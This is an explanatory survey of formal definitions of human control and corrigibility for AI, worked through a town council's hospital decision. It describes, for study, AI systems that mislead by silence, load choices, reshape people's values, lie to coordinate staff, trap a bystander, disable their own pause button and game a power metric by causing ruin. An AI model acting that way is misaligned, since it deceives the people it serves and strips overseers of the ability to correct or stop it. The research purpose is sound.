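The objectives' weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for bypassing the human or lying. Nayebi proves that in a simple game, where the AI can act at once, wait for approval or switch itself off, such an AI's best policy is always to wait. This holds even if the human is not very rational, because the AI is rewarded for waiting, not for the quality of the human's answer.

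An AI that always waits for approval protects people only if they refuse approval when they should. Nayebi proves that a corrigible AI can do harm on average and that a beneficial one can be incorrigible. To show that this design benefits people, Nayebi assumes that the overseer is vigilant and that stopping is harmless on average, and then applies Carey and Everitt's result. Carey and Everitt treat ensuring vigilance as part of what makes an AI shutdown instructable, whereas Nayebi's proof leaves it to the overseer.

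Under the same assumptions, Nayebi shows that when an AI has learned its objectives imperfectly, the chance of a failure, such as lying or acting without approval, grows at most in proportion to the errors in what it has learned and how it plans. If that chance is at most 1% and the most the task could gain or lose is 100, the human's average result can't fall below −1. That limit applies to a vigilant overseer, but one who approves everything could do much worse even if the AI never fails.

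Truthfulness helps with vigilance, but less than one might hope. In Nayebi's design, an AI is truthful if everything it says is true, so an AI that says nothing is also truthful. If the hospital AI had to be truthful, it couldn't report that all was well on a bad night, but it could still say nothing.

People also cannot always learn from inspecting an AI whether they should stop it. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI will ever violate corrigibility after an attacker has modified it. Overseers can feasibly check its behaviour over a limited period, which suggests that they would have to repeat the checks for as long as the AI was running.

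### Could the council have called the AI off?

The AI that reports the floods at River is shutdown instructable. The council could dismiss it the next day without loss, and the report helps the council judge whether the AI's work is worth having. This matches the ordinary judgment that the council is in control. But the match is less significant than it seems, because an AI that kept quiet about the floods could also be shutdown instructable, provided that its work was good enough on average.

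With the loaded shortlist, obedience and caution hold. The council could discard the AI and draw up its own list. Whether vigilance holds depends on how often the AI leaves out sites that the council would have chosen. If it does so regularly, the council would do better without it and should ask it to stop. The council doesn't ask, because it hasn't noticed the omissions, so the AI has failed to ensure vigilance. If the AI's lists are usually excellent and the omission of Hill is a rare exception, trusting them is reasonable and the AI passes. Either way, the council has lost Hill as an option. "Stop" is also a very blunt instruction for a council that wants a site put back on a list.

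The definition works best for the indispensable manager. The AI is not cautious, so it is not shutdown instructable, and the council no longer controls whether it keeps running. Like the ordinary judgment, this conclusion is only about the AI and does not mean that the town has lost control of the hospital.

There is no clear verdict on the councillors whom the AI persuades to care more about running costs than distance. They could have ended the briefings at any time without harm, so the AI is obedient and cautious. But vigilance depends on *U*, and the councillors' values have changed by the end. By their original values, they should have stopped the briefings before the vote, and the AI failed to ensure that they did, but by their final values they had no reason to stop. In Carey and Everitt's model, changes in values come from outside, to test whether the AI would still obey. The model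 has no rule for deciding which values count when the AI itself has changed them.

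## Can control be measured by how many goals people could achieve?

The number of goals people could achieve can show how much control they have, but not whether they control the things they care about. This measure is attractive because it doesn't require knowing what people really want, whereas Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution both do. It can also show a partial loss of control, while the earlier tests give only a pass or a fail.

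### Empowerment

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed the best-known measure of this kind, which doesn't refer to goals. They wanted a measure of control that would apply to any animal, person or machine. They noticed that nearby sugar gives a bacterium more options, as status does for a chimpanzee and money in the bank does for a person. In the board game Othello, players do better on average when they have more moves available.

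Counting the available actions isn't enough, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat a person's actions as a message, and what the person later perceives as the message received. Empowerment is the most information that the actions can carry:

empowerment = max *M*(*A*; *S*)

Here *A* is a sequence of actions and *S* is what the person perceives afterwards. *M*(*A*; *S*) is their mutual information, which is how much one can learn about *A* from *S* on average. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. The unit is the bit, which is the information in one choice between two equally likely options.

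Suppose a visitor to the hospital faces four doors, each leading to a different ward. An observer could tell which door she chose from the ward she ends up in, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the doors lead to the same ward, she can reach only three wards and her empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If all four lead to the same ward, her empowerment is zero. It is also zero if a machine sends her to a ward at random whichever door she opens, even though she might end up in any of them.

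Only effects that a person can perceive count toward their empowerment. Being able to make a particular neuron fire adds nothing if only a neurosurgeon can detect it. But the effects don't have to be useful. An animal that can produce a flash of light in the dark and see it has more empowerment, even if the flash does it no good.

### Influence over things nobody wants

Counting useless effects becomes a serious problem once an AI tries to increase someone's empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One AI blocks all four goals and gives the person a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, so there are eight possibilities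 per step and 8³ = 512 in total. Their empowerment is log₂ 512 = 9 bits.

Another AI freezes the switches and lets the person reach whichever goal they like. The person can reach one of the four goals at the first, second or third step, or reach none, which gives 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits. An AI that maximised empowerment would therefore hand over the switches.

Miswired controls do not reduce empowerment either. Suppose a vote for North builds the hospital at River, a vote for River builds it at Hill, and a vote for Hill builds it at North. The votes still determine the site, so the council keeps its 1.58 bits, but if it doesn't know about the swap, it will never get the site it wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result about how much a person's behaviour reveals about their goal. In their example, someone with working controls achieves their goal 90% of the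 time, and someone with swapped controls never does, but an observer learns 0.9 bits about the person's goal in both cases.

### Counting goals instead

Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) measures power by the goals a person could attain. In their revised theory, published in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), a goal is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which the town has a working hospital at Hill.

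The calculation starts with the person's capability for each goal, which is the chance that they would attain the goal if they pursued it, reduced for delay. Capability is 1 if the goal already holds. If it doesn't, capability is 0 when no steps are left, and otherwise it is the average capability at the next step multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a goal that the council is certain to reach in ten steps has a capability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Capability resembles Turner's attainable utility, but it always lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to compare across people.

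Working out these chances requires a model of how people pursue each goal, including the mistakes they make. The swapped votes therefore count as a loss. A council pursuing Hill would vote for Hill and get North, so its capability for Hill is zero.

A person's power is then

*I* = log₂ (*C*₁^*ζ* + *C*₂^*ζ* + … + *C*ₙ^*ζ*)

where *C*₁ to *C*ₙ are their capabilities for each possible goal. The exponent *ζ* sets how much reliability matters, and Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. The table shows some results with that exponent, ignoring delay.

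| What the person can attain | Sum of squares | Power |
|---|---|---|
| One goal for certain, with no alternative | 1 | 0 bits |
| Four goals, each for certain | 4 | 2 bits |
| Eight goals, each for certain | 8 | 3 bits |
| Four goals, each with a chance of ½ | 4 × ¼ = 1 | 0 bits |
| Four goals, each with a chance of ¼ whatever they do | 4 × 1⁄16 = ¼ | −2 bits |

(The revised theory requires that every state of the world satisfy at least one possible goal. The present state then always contributes 1 to the sum, which keeps power from falling below zero. The table leaves that goal out.)

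The last row explains why the exponent is 2. A person who can pick any of four outcomes has 2 bits. If pure chance picks instead, nature has all the power under the revised theory, and it seems reasonable for the person's score to be as far below zero as it was above. Only an exponent of 2 gives that score. But it also harshly scores a council with an even chance of getting whichever of four sites it wants no higher than a council stuck with one site. With an exponent of 1, the first council would have 1 bit, the same as if it had a certain choice between two sites.

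### Where the formula comes from

The revised theory derives most of the formula from axioms, which are requirements that any measure of power should arguably meet.

| Requirement | What it forces |
|---|---|
| The labels on goals don't matter, each goal's contribution is independent of the others, and unreachable goals add nothing | Power depends on a sum with one term for each goal |
| Power rises if a likely goal becomes likelier and an unlikely goal becomes less likely by the same amount | Doubling a capability more than doubles its term |
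| Delaying every goal equally doesn't change which of two situations gives more power | Each term is the capability raised to a fixed exponent, which the previous requirement puts above 1 |
| Power over two unrelated matters adds up | Power is the logarithm of the sum |

The last requirement is easy to check. If the council can choose among four sites and, separately, between two builders, the first choice gives it 2 bits and the second gives it 1 bit. Together, the choices give eight combinations, which is 3 bits.

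The axioms allow many definitions of capability, and Heitzig and Potham chose the discounted chance because it was the simplest. They also chose the exponent of 2, though any number above 1 would satisfy the axioms.

### Whose power?

An AI can increase one person's options at someone else's expense. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), the original version of the bystander study described earlier, places a user, a bystander and an AI assistant in a small grid world with walls, movable boxes and a narrow hallway. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for touching a key and then reaching a star. Both can stand on the star at once, so they don't have to compete. The assistant doesn't know where either of them wants to go, and learns by trial and error to increase the user's empowerment.

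The assistant learned to push a box into the hallway, which trapped the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by moving aside, and could have pulled the box back later, but its objective gave it no reason to do either. When Yang and colleagues let another assistant freeze the bystander for four steps at a time, it learned to do so. Three other objectives that ignore people's goals, including a count of the positions the user could reach, had the same effect.

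The empowerment-maximising assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of 110 arrangements of the key and the star. In the other four, the star was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't block it with a box. The researchers designed the grids to contain a bottleneck, and they note that the problem doesn't arise in every layout. But hospitals have plenty of bottlenecks, and an AI that worked for one surgeon could do much the same by reserving every free operating theatre.

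The remedy that Yang and colleagues tried was to add the two people's empowerment together. Heitzig and Potham instead combine people's power in a way that gives extra weight to those who have little:

*P* = −log₂ (2^(−*ξI*₁) + 2^(−*ξI*₂) + …)

Here *I*₁, *I*₂ and so on are each person's power, and *ξ* sets how much extra weight the weakest get. Suppose two people have 1 bit each and *ξ* is 1. Their terms are ½ and ½, so the sum is 1 and *P* is 0. If the AI takes away one person's last choice, that person's term rises to 1. The other person's term shrinks as they gain power but never reaches zero, so the sum stays above 1 and *P* stays below its original value of 0, however much power the second person gains.

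This protection weakens as the number of people grows. Gains to at most 2^*ξ* − 1 others who also start with 1 bit cannot outweigh the loss of one person's last bit. Protecting one resident against 10,000 others would require a *ξ* above 13. The axioms behind the formula require either that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one always raises the total, or that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for some losses. They do not fix the size of *ξ*.

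*P* may also rise when the AI takes options away from somebody. Suppose a bystander has 4 bits and a user has 1 bit, and the AI can leave the bystander with 2 bits and the user with 3. With *ξ* at 1, *P* rises from about 0.8 to 1.4, even though the bystander has lost 12 of their 16 options, because the formula depends only on how much power people have, not on who had it before. This change may be fair, as taxes may be fair, but the bystander has still lost some control.

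To cover the future, the AI combines *P* over all later times:

*L* = −log₂ *E*[(Σ *γ*^*u* · 2^(−*ηP*ᵤ))^*ρ*]

*P*ᵤ is people's combined power *u* steps from now, *γ* discounts the future, and *E* averages over what might happen. The numbers *η* and *ρ* penalise power that is uneven over time or uncertain. The axioms would also allow formulas that reward unevenness and uncertainty, but Heitzig and Potham chose not to use them.

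### Swapping four goals for eight

Suppose the town's council can choose a maternity ward, an emergency department, a children's clinic or a hospice, and is certain to get whichever it chooses. An AI makes all four impossible and offers eight kinds of cosmetic surgery centre instead. The council's power rises from 2 bits to 3. But if the council wanted any of the original four, it can no longer get it, and under Turner's test the AI would obstruct all four goals.

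This is unavoidable if labels don't matter, because eight goals are then always better than four, whichever goals they are. Heitzig and Potham deliberately ignore people's actual goals. They argue that these goals change, that observers can't reliably work them out from behaviour, and that any prediction of them will be uncertain. The revised theory explores the hypothesis that an AI that knows nothing about people's goals could be both safe and useful.

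Their reasoning works if nothing is known about which goal the council has. If the council is equally likely to have any of the 12 goals, the original four give it a one-in-three chance of getting what it wants and the new eight give it two in three. But everyone knows something about what a town wants from a hospital, so nobody would treat all 12 goals as equally likely.

Heitzig and Potham also mention a compromise in which the AI gives more weight to likelier goals and updates the weights as it learns. Suppose each of the original four goals has a weight of 0.2 and each of the new eight has 0.025. The swap then reduces the weighted sum from 0.8 to 0.2, so power falls by 2 bits instead of rising by 1. This is a much better result, but the AI now needs accurate beliefs about what people want, a requirement the theory was meant to avoid.

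The measure also depends on how the goals are divided up. If "a hospital at River" is split into eight goals, one for each possible roof colour, an AI could block North and Hill, offer every colour at River, and raise the council's power from 1.58 bits to 3. The revised theory comes with the caveat that a list of goals can be badly drawn or manipulated in this way. One suggested remedy is to count every possible state of the world as a goal. This removes the need for a separate list, but it would also make every arrangement of the seven useless switches a goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, do not claim that empowerment or individual power would be a safe objective by itself.

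### What an AI with this objective would do

In Heitzig and Potham's proposal, the AI usually chooses actions that increase *L*, but not always the action that increases it most, because *L* may leave out something important about power.

A test of the 2025 version used a simulated grid with one person and one robot. A locked door that only the robot could open stood between the person and their goal. The robot was not given the goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The result is encouraging, but the test was very simple and included nobody else whom the robot could have harmed.

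Most of the other results come from mathematical examples, including one about how many options an AI should offer. An AI that maximised empowerment would offer as many as possible, but Heitzig and Potham's AI would stop at some point because capability takes people's mistakes into account. For example, someone might find the option they want 79% of the time on a menu of three, 60% on a menu of six and 28% on a menu of twenty. Heitzig and Potham's model gives this person about 0.9 bits of power with three options, 1.1 with six and 0.6 with twenty.

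The AI would also follow orders, since a person who can direct it can attain more goals. It would commit in advance to particular responses, so that people could plan around its behaviour. Before acting on an order, it might ask for confirmation, especially if the person could not change their mind afterwards. If people give the wrong answer 10% of the time and the discount factor is 0.99, asking once raises their capability to get what they want from about 0.89 to 0.96. Asking again would lower it slightly, because each extra question takes time and gives them another chance to make a mistake.

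A less welcome consequence is that the AI may deceive people about each other. Suppose the hospital can stay open over a holiday only if most of the staff come in, and each will come only if they expect the rest to. The AI could increase everyone's chances of keeping it open by falsely telling each of them that the others have already agreed. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the AI for leaving people with false expectations of one another. They also warn that the AI could gain more power than it gives, for example by making scientific discoveries that only it can understand.

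The AI may also refuse to let people pause it. In one worked example, a person has 100 bits of power while the AI is running and 90 while it is paused. The AI will probably disable a button that would destroy it, and it leaves the pause button working only if it expects the person to use it in less than about one in eleven opportunities. The limit is stricter for a more useful AI. By the same approximation, an AI that added 50 bits would allow only about one pause in fifty opportunities.

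Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such behaviour is undesirable, because it happens only when it increases people's total power. But an AI that keeps its pause button only while people rarely want to use it is not obedient in Carey and Everitt's sense. It also has to judge for itself how much people would lose without its help, and it would resist correction most strongly when it overestimated its own usefulness. One could reduce this danger by giving the AI some other task and using *L* as a limit, so that the AI is forbidden to let people's power fall. Heitzig and Potham mention this option, but warn that there may be situations where no action satisfies the limit.

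### The hospital in bits

The flood report increases the council's power. Without it, a council that wanted a hospital safe from floods might build at River by mistake, so its capability for that goal is lower. Measuring power this way improves on non-obstruction and shutdown instructability, because an AI could satisfy both while keeping quiet about the floods. Empowerment is the same with or without the report, because the council could build at the same three sites either way.

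With the loaded shortlist, the council's power over the site falls from 1.58 bits to 1, because a council that wanted Hill wouldn't notice its absence. If there were an even chance that a resident would ask about Hill in time, the sum would be 1 + 1 + ¼ and the council would have 1.17 bits. This fits the ordinary judgment that the loss is real but easy to reverse. If the council itself had told the AI to leave out steep sites, it would lose no power, because a council that wanted Hill would not have given that order. With the loaded shortlist, though, the AI could hide the loss by adding a disused quarry and a marsh, which would give the council 2 bits, more than it started with, even though it still couldn't get Hill.

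An AI manager that becomes indispensable barely lowers the town's score. Suppose the town can attain 1,024 goals with the AI's help, and one of them is to run the hospital safely without the AI. Losing that goal reduces the town's power from 10 bits to 9.999. The high score fits the judgment that the town can still run its hospital as it likes, but it doesn't reflect the council's inability to stop the AI. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it might break down or become corrupted at any time. It would then have a reason to keep the staff trained, because their future power would depend on that training.

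The councillors whom the AI persuades to care more about running costs lose no power on this measure. Their power depends on how well they would do if they wanted short journeys or low costs, and they could have had either by voting for River or North respectively. The calculation does not use their actual goal, so changing it cannot lower the score. Someone could instead model councillors who set out to get short journeys and give up halfway through the briefings. Their capability for River would then fall, but the measure, like non-obstruction, would not distinguish the AI from a persuasive treasurer.

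## Would the outcome change if people wanted something else?

If people control an outcome, it should change when what they want changes. This alone doesn't show that they have control, because the outcome might change in the wrong direction, or their actions might play no part in the change. But checking for it can reveal an AI that leads people to the same choice whatever they wanted at first, which counting the goals people can achieve would miss.

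### Turner's shoes

Turner gives the example of someone who asks an AI for help with buying shoes. With an AI that doesn't manipulate people, shoppers buy the colour they prefer. If the shopper would have ended up with blue shoes whatever they preferred beforehand, the AI has probably manipulated them. But blue might be the only colour in their size, in which case an honest assistant would also sell them blue shoes whatever they preferred.

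Mutual information, the quantity behind empowerment, makes the test exact. Here it measures how much one can learn about what someone wanted, *W*, from the outcome, *O*:

*M*(*W*; *O*) = Σ *p*(*w*, *o*) log₂ [*p*(*w*, *o*) / (*p*(*w*) *p*(*o*))]

*p*(*w*, *o*) is the chance that the person wants *w* and gets *o*, *p*(*w*) is the chance that they want *w*, and *p*(*o*) is the chance that they get *o*. The sum covers every combination of *w* and *o*.

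Suppose a shopper is equally likely to want red or blue shoes.

- **The shopper always gets the colour they want.** Two combinations can occur, each with a chance of ½. Multiplying the separate chances gives ½ × ½ = ¼. Each combination therefore adds ½ × log₂ 2 = ½, and the total is 1 bit.
- **The shopper always gets blue.** Two combinations can again occur, each with a chance of ½, but the separate chances now multiply to ½ × 1 = ½. Each combination adds ½ × log₂ 1 = 0, so the total is 0 bits.

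If the AI talks half of the shoppers who want red into buying blue, the score is about 0.31 bits.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this kind of quantity "goal revelation" and distinguish two ways it can fall short. People with different goals may behave the same way, or they may behave differently and get the same result. A hospital AI could talk the council into voting for North, whatever its members first wanted, or it could ignore the votes and send the builders there anyway. Both would score 0 bits, but only the AI that changes the council's votes resembles the shoe seller.

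A low score is a reliable warning that people often don't get what they want. If someone is equally likely to want either of two outcomes, Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that they must score at least 0.53 bits to get what they want 90% of the time. Someone who scores 0 can do no better than chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest a related check for AI systems already in use, which compares how often people reach the goals they pursue with how often they would reach them by luck.

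The score also depends on which wants the test includes. If 99 out of 100 shoppers want blue, a shop that gives everyone what they want scores only 0.08 bits, because what shoppers want hardly varies. The test therefore has to include things that people might have wanted but don't.

### High scores without control

A shop that always sells people the opposite of what they want still gets a full score, here 1 bit, because anyone who sees which shoes a shopper bought can work out which ones the shopper wanted. The council's miswired votes also get a full score.

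A shop that gives shoppers the shoes they want may still leave them without control. It could read their preferences from their faces and ignore what they ask for. Or it could toss a coin to choose the colour and then persuade the shopper to want it. In both cases the shoes match the shopper's wants perfectly, for a score of 1 bit, but nothing the shopper does affects which shoes they get.

Turner met similar difficulties when trying to measure corrigibility. The measure is the maximum possible mutual information between the plan a person follows now and the policy the AI follows later. It is zero if every plan available to the person leaves the AI with the same policy. But Turner acknowledges that an AI could score well by adopting the opposite of the policy people asked for, or by killing them just before it adopted the right one.

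On this measure, persuasion is harmless if people have some plan that would let them ignore it. Turner imagines an AI and a person choosing the colour of a room. The AI's persuasion defeats a casual attempt to paint the walls red but not a determined one, whereas its manipulation has some chance of working whatever the person does. The distinction is clear in a game whose rules determine which attempts succeed. It is much harder to tell whether real people could have resisted a persuasive AI if they had tried hard.

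### Scoring outcomes by the person's own values

In 2024 Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a measure of power that deals with the opposite-colour shop. It scores each outcome by the person's own values:

power(*x*) = *E*[*v*(*d*)] − *E*[*v*(*d*′)]

Here *x* is the person's surroundings, including the AI, and *E* is an average. The other symbols, with "~" meaning "drawn at random from", are:

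- *v* ~ *Q* and *v*′ ~ *Q* are two separate sets of values that the person might have. *Q* is a fixed list of possible values, with a probability for each.
- *a* ~ *P*(*A* | *x*, *v*) is what the person would do if they had values *v*.
- *d* ~ *P*(*D* | *x*, *v*′, *a*) is what would happen if they did *a* but really had values *v*′.
- *a*′ ~ *P*(*A* | *x*, *v*′) is what they would do if they had values *v*′.
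- *d*′ ~ *P*(*D* | *x*, *v*′, *a*′) is what would happen then.

Power is therefore how much better things turn out, judged by *v*, when the person acts on *v* than when they act on other values. In both cases the person's actual values are *v*′, so an AI can't raise the score by reading those values directly and ignoring what the person does.

The table applies the formula to the shoe shops. A shopper's favourite colour is worth 1 to them and the other colour is worth −1.

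| What the shop does | Mutual information | Harms's power |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the colour the shopper asks for | 1 bit | 1 |
| Talks half of those who want red into buying blue | 0.31 bits | ½ |
| Sells everyone blue | 0 bits | 0 |
| Sells the opposite colour | 1 bit | −1 |
| Reads the shopper's face and ignores the request | 1 bit | 0 |
| Tosses a coin, then persuades the shopper to want the result | 1 bit | 0 |

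The coin-tossing shop scores 0 because *x* includes the result of the toss. Once the coin has landed, the shopper gets the same colour whatever they want or do.

Harms gives the example of a queen, Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time, and her servants bring what she orders 70% of the time. By her own values, her meals are worth 44.5 on average. If she had ordered according to random values, they would have been worth about 13.3. Her power is the difference, about 31. If her servants always brought what she ordered, it would rise to about 57. But if they ignored her orders and worked out her favourite from her body language, her power would be zero, even though she would get pizza every day.

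A reader asked why an AI built to increase this kind of power would not push people into ordering whatever was easiest to provide. Harms replied with the case of an AI that makes everyone order pizza. The person then says "Pizza, please!" whatever their values are, so *a* and *a*′ are the same and

power(*x*) = *E*[*v*(*d*)] − *E*[*v*(*d*′)] = 0

because *d* and *d*′ both come from *P*(*D* | *x*, *v*′, pizza). Alice would score 80 on both sides of the minus sign. She would get her favourite meal, but she would have got it even if she had hated pizza.

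Harms used a fixed *Q* because, if the measure used the values people are actually likely to have, an AI could often increase people's power by making their values more random. He proposed giving simpler sets of values more weight in *Q*, but admitted that this was somewhat arbitrary.

### Comparing people's values with what they would have been

A fixed *Q* removes the reward for making people's values random, but it doesn't penalise an AI for changing them. Harms noted that an AI would still reshape people's values if this gave them more power. He therefore added a further condition:

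corrigibility(*π*) = empowerment(*π*) × sim(*P*(*V* | *π*), *P*(*V* | *π*₀))

Here *π* is the AI's policy and *π*₀ is the policy of doing nothing. Empowerment, in Harms's sense, is how much more power people can expect to have under *π* than under *π*₀. The function sim compares the values people are likely to have in the two cases, and equals 1 if those values are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.

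Suppose that without briefings, the council has a 90% chance of caring most about short journeys and a 10% chance of caring most about running costs. The AI's briefings reverse those chances. Under one version of sim that Harms suggests, the similarity between the two sets of chances is about 0.17. The AI would need to give the council almost six times as much extra power to score as well as an AI that left the council's values alone.

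Harms admitted that this condition penalises good influence too. It discourages an AI from helping people change in ways they would welcome on reflection, even by talking to them about the history of philosophy. He thought the condition might also lead an AI to brainwash people into unlearning what it had taught them.

A commenter pointed out that the condition would also stop an AI from protecting people against manipulation by others. If a property developer would have talked the council into wanting River, but the AI's warning led the council to keep preferring North, the condition would treat that preference as changed by the AI. Harms agreed, and added that the AI might even manipulate people on behalf of whoever would otherwise have influenced them.

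His suggested repair was to make the comparison much shorter. One could imagine that the AI has a tiny chance of freezing for the next minute, and ask what people's values would be if it did. If asked, the AI could then build its overseer a fortress against outside influence, because one minute without the AI would hardly change what the overseer valued. But losing any one minute from several months of briefings would hardly change the council's values either. Like Turner's series of advertising AIs, an AI could move those values a long way in steps that are each too small to matter.

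### A formula that rewards ruin

About a year later, Harms reported a far worse flaw in the formula for power. An AI could get a very high score by ruining the world.

The formula subtracts *E*[*v*(*d*′)], so the AI gains if *d*′ is terrible. Harms noticed in 2024 that this might be a problem, but thought the AI would do best by obeying people. Then he considered an AI that knows both what people want and what they ask for. This AI obeys a request if it doesn't match what the person wants, and makes the world as bad as possible if it does.

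In the shoe shop, suppose a ruined world is worth −100 to everyone. For *d*, the request comes from *v* while the shopper has values *v*′. These match half the time, so the average is half of −100 plus half of 1, or −49.5. For *d*′, the request and the values both come from *v*′, so they always match and the average is −100. The power is therefore −49.5 − (−100) = 50.5, while an obedient shop scores only 1.

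Real people mostly ask for what they want, so the AI would mostly ruin the world and obey only in the imagined cases that raise its score. Harms adds that it could easily ruin things by making itself incorrigible.

The formula could be repaired by dropping the subtracted average and keeping only *E*[*v*(*d*)]. This removes the reward for causing ruin, but it also removes the comparison that gave forced pizza a score of zero. An AI that made everyone order pizza would now score well if most of the values in *Q* favoured pizza. Harms also worried that when a request was ambiguous, the AI would do whatever suited the most common values, which might mean gathering power for itself until the person made their wishes clear. He tried another version that used a third set of random values, but it was more complicated and still had a minus sign. He concluded that the formula was useful only as a cautionary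 tale.

No one who read the original post had noticed the flaw, although Harms had warned that the formula was certainly wrong in some way and should not be central to any training process. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025), written before he found the flaw, still listed training on a formal measure of corrigibility among several methods to try, and cited his work on such a measure. This is a good reason to look for the strangest policy that would score well on a definition of control before anyone trains an AI on it.

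### Should corrigibility be an AI's only goal?

Harms withdrew the formula but kept the proposal it was meant to support, which is to build an AI whose only goal is corrigibility. He means that the AI should actively help its overseer understand it and fix its flaws and mistakes, as well as obey an order to stop.

Potham and Harms give the example of an AI that finds a refrigerator door open. It closes the door, because the owner could easily warm the food again but could not unspoil it, and tells the owner in case they left the door open on purpose. The AI doesn't need to know whether the owner wanted the door open, because it keeps both outcomes available.

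Harms argues that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal because any other goal would give it a reason to resist correction. For example, an AI trained to be both corrigible and ethical might learn a slightly wrong version of ethics and then deceive its overseers to protect it. However, a purely corrigible AI has no ethics of its own. Harms says it should build a bioweapon if its overseer insists, after checking repeatedly that the overseer understands the consequences. He considers misuse probably the greatest flaw of the approach. Even if the overseer stayed in control of such an AI, everyone else might lose control to the overseer.

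Other researchers doubt that corrigibility has to be the only goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible without making the AI worse at its task. The AI predicts how much reward it would get if it could block changes to itself at no cost, and pursues that predicted reward without regard for later consequences. It gains nothing by actually blocking a change, because the prediction already assumes it could. The method produced corrigible behaviour in simple simulated worlds and, through instructions in the prompt, in language models. But accepting changes is only part of what Harms wants, since an AI could accept every change and still influence which changes people ask for.

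Harms also revised his account of how people might build a corrigible AI, which had relied on Christiano's idea that corrigibility is a basin of attraction. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the basin as an abstract way of thinking about how engineers find problems, understand them and design fixes. Harms now thinks the image makes this process look easier than it is. An AI that behaves almost perfectly might still need an entirely new design to become fully corrigible, so small adjustments might never be enough.

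Harms is also more pessimistic about finding the faults. A mechanic can adjust a grinding engine until the noise stops, then drive the car to check whether the problem is gone. With a very powerful AI, that last test could be a catastrophe. He expects that without a much better theory of how minds work, engineers will run out of visible faults to fix long before the AI is truly corrigible.

He still believes corrigibility is the least dangerous goal to give such an AI, though he thinks it would almost certainly be wiser not to build one yet. Corrigibility is simpler than human values, and people have a better chance of recovering if they get it slightly wrong. There was little evidence either way when 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, interviewed him in October 2025. He said essentially nobody had tested the idea in practice.

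Without a formula, an AI would have to learn from examples what it means to leave people in control. The commenter who had raised the problem of outside manipulation feared that these examples would jumble together different ideas about manipulation. Harms agreed that one would have to start with such examples, and suggested choosing cautious, uncontroversial ones.

### If the council had wanted Hill

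The flood report makes the choice of site depend more closely on what the council wants. Suppose the council is equally likely to care most about short journeys or about safety from floods. Without the report, it builds at River either way, so the site carries 0 bits of information about its priorities. With the report, a council that cares most about safety builds at North instead, so the site carries 1 bit. The report also does better on Harms's measure, as long as "values" means the council's priorities and not its liking for River. If "values" means its liking for River, the report has changed the council's values and the similarity condition penalises it.

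The loaded shortlist makes the outcome depend less on what the council wants. Suppose the council is equally likely to want each site, and would vote for North if it wanted Hill but didn't see Hill on the list. The mutual information falls from 1.58 bits to 0.92. If the site the council wants is worth 1 to it and the others are worth 0, Harms's measure falls from ⅔ to ⅓. Both results fit the ordinary judgment that the council has lost some control over the choice.

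For the indispensable manager, the answer depends on the outcome. Harms measures power over a particular part of the world, such as Alice's diet. The council still has a great deal of power over how the hospital treats its patients. But it will keep the AI running whether it wants a safe hospital with the AI or without it, so its power over that choice is 0 bits. Scoring each outcome separately matches ordinary judgment better than giving a single number for everything the town could achieve.

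When the AI persuades the councillors to care more about running costs than distance, Turner's test uses the preferences they had before the briefings. If the AI would have persuaded them to choose North whatever they had cared about at first, it has probably manipulated them. The case against the AI is weaker if a council with a stronger attachment to short journeys would not have been persuaded. We can't tell which is true from the council's history, which contains only one set of starting preferences. We would need to see how the AI briefed many different councils, or have a reliable way to predict how it would brief them.

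Turner's test can't distinguish such an AI from a treasurer who would have persuaded every council with true facts, and neither can non-obstruction or a similarity condition like Harms's.

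## Does it matter whether the AI is trying to steer people?

The treasurer and the AI may have different reasons for what they say. A treasurer whose job is to report running costs will report them whichever site they favour. The AI might mention them only because doing so moves the councillors towards North. On one view, this difference matters because an AI's influence takes control away from people only when the AI selects its actions for their effect on what people choose.

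This would explain how someone can manipulate people by telling the truth. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep a person off a plane and tells them about real, recent crashes. On this view, designers also wouldn't have to work out which changes to people's minds are good if they could build an AI that had nothing to gain from any of them.

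### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues find four ideas in existing definitions of manipulation. The first is incentive, which an AI has if influencing people increases its reward in training. For example, a recommender system, which picks posts or videos, may get more reward if its users become more predictable. But an AI may never act on an incentive, perhaps because it had too little training to discover that it could.

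On one account, an AI intends to influence someone if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves some objective. A definition that didn't require intent would cover an AI that misled somebody once, by accident, while trying out random actions. But requiring intent makes a definition hard to apply, because researchers don't agree on how to measure it. Partly for this reason, Carey and Everitt defined shutdown instructability by the AI's behaviour, which researchers can test without looking inside the system.

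One definition of intent, which Ashton based on criminal law, requires that the AI could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. This definition is too broad for the council. An AI that reports the floods at River and happens to favour North meets all four conditions, even if it would have reported floods at North just as promptly.

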